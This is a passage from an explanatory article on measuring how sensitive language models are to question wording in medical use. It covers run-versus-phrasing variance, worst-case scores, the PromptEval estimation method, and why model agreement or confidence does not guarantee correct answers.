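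This experiment covers one model from 2025, but typing errors also lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-5.4 in thinking mode.

### Testing a system before relying on it

Alkaeed and colleagues recommend explicitly testing a language model's robustness before using it in medical care. For example, if a clinic wants a model to tell patients whether they need an appointment, the model's average score on exam questions wouldn't show how its advice changes with patients' wording.

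The clinic should take its phrasings from real patients' messages. Model-written paraphrases may be too easy. *Brittlebench* suggests that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have standardized the language, or may have suited the models because another model wrote them. A clinician should then check that all the phrasings of a case describe the same patient and call for the same advice.

Each phrasing needs several runs to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. If the clinic draws m phrasings at random and runs each r times, the variance of the average result for one case is

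V(wording)/m + V(noise)/(m × r)

More runs of the same phrasing reduce only the second term. Suppose a third of all phrasings lead to the right advice 40% of the time and the others 80% of the time. The average over ten runs of one random phrasing then has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 15 for one run each of ten random phrasings. So if its budget is limited, the clinic should favor more phrasings over more runs, but it needs to run some phrasings at least twice to estimate the noise between runs.

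Random variation between runs can also distort worst-case scores. A model that gives the right advice 98% of the time regardless of wording will make at least one mistake in ten single runs 18% of the time. If the clinic first takes the most common answer from five runs of each phrasing, that figure falls below 0.1%. This measures the effect of wording more fairly, but a patient who asks only once still faces the 2% error rate, so the clinic should report that rate too.

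The results should include the average score, the score with the worst phrasings, and the share of cases in which the advice changed. The direction of the change also matters, because an unnecessary appointment is usually less harmful than a missed emergency.

The test also needs to include edits that should change the answer, such as removing the symptom that makes an appointment necessary. Otherwise, a system that recommends an appointment to everyone would look consistent.

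Testing many phrasings can be expensive. With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, a full test takes 100,000 runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that estimates the scores from a small fraction of these runs:

1. Software repeatedly picks one of the least-used templates and pairs it with one of the least-used questions. With 2,000 runs, each template gets 20 questions and each question appears in two templates.
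2. A statistical model uses the results to estimate how good each template is (θ) and how hard each question is (β).
3. For every pair that was not run, it predicts the probability of a right answer.
4. Each template's estimated score combines its observed results with these predictions.

In the simplest version, the predicted probability is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A template with ability θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty β = 0 and a 27% chance with a harder question, where β = 2. Educational researchers use the same formula to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. If a template correctly answers 14 of the 20 questions it is tested on, and the predicted probabilities for the other 980 add up to 620, its estimated score is (14 + 620)/1,000, or 63.4%.

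On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median of this distribution to describe typical performance and the 95% quantile to describe what an expert prompt writer might achieve. They suggest the 5% quantile, which about 95% of templates exceed, for products whose users are the general public and may know nothing about writing prompts.

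PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template improves the chance of success on every question. In Sadrieh's experiments, though, the best phrasing often differed from question to question. PromptEval can still estimate average scores well if these differences cancel out over many questions, but it doesn't show which answers would change. It also covers only the templates the tester supplies.

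### Agreement and confidence as warning signs

If a question has one correct answer and a model answers it differently when it is rephrased, at least one of those answers must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right. Flan-PaLM's answers to MedQA questions were wrong 17.5% of the time even where its sampled chains of thought agreed most. Those chains all came from the same prompt, so their agreement could not show whether its wording had caused an error. Comparing answers across phrasings can help detect errors caused by wording, but not a false fact that the model repeats in response to every phrasing.

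Training for consistency can lead a model to give the same wrong answer however a question is phrased. Sadrieh looked at six questions, each asking for the more plausible of two causes or effects, on which a model trained on randomly mixed phrasings was especially inconsistent. After training with merged gradients, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the six questions, but its answer to one of those four was wrong.

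A question that a model gets wrong with every phrasing has zero variance and makes the model look more stable. Sadrieh therefore measured variance only on questions that the model answered correctly with at least one phrasing. If a model always fails half of the questions and has an average variance of 0.10 on the rest, including the failed questions would lower the average to 0.05.

Xie and colleagues found a similar group among their 12,000 instructions. They call it "Consistent Mediocrity": instructions whose scores varied less than the median across rewrites but averaged below the median.

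A model's confidence is not a reliable substitute for testing several phrasings. When Alkaeed and colleagues reworded questions for 16 medical and general models, changes in confidence were only weakly associated with changes in the answer. Confidence itself was also only weakly related to accuracy, and many models remained overconfident even when inaccurate or inconsistent. These were small open models with at most eight billion parameters, so larger models may estimate their own accuracy better.

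A clinic could send cases with conflicting answers to a clinician, but it would also need to check a random sample of the cases where all the answers agree. Otherwise it would miss the errors the model makes consistently.
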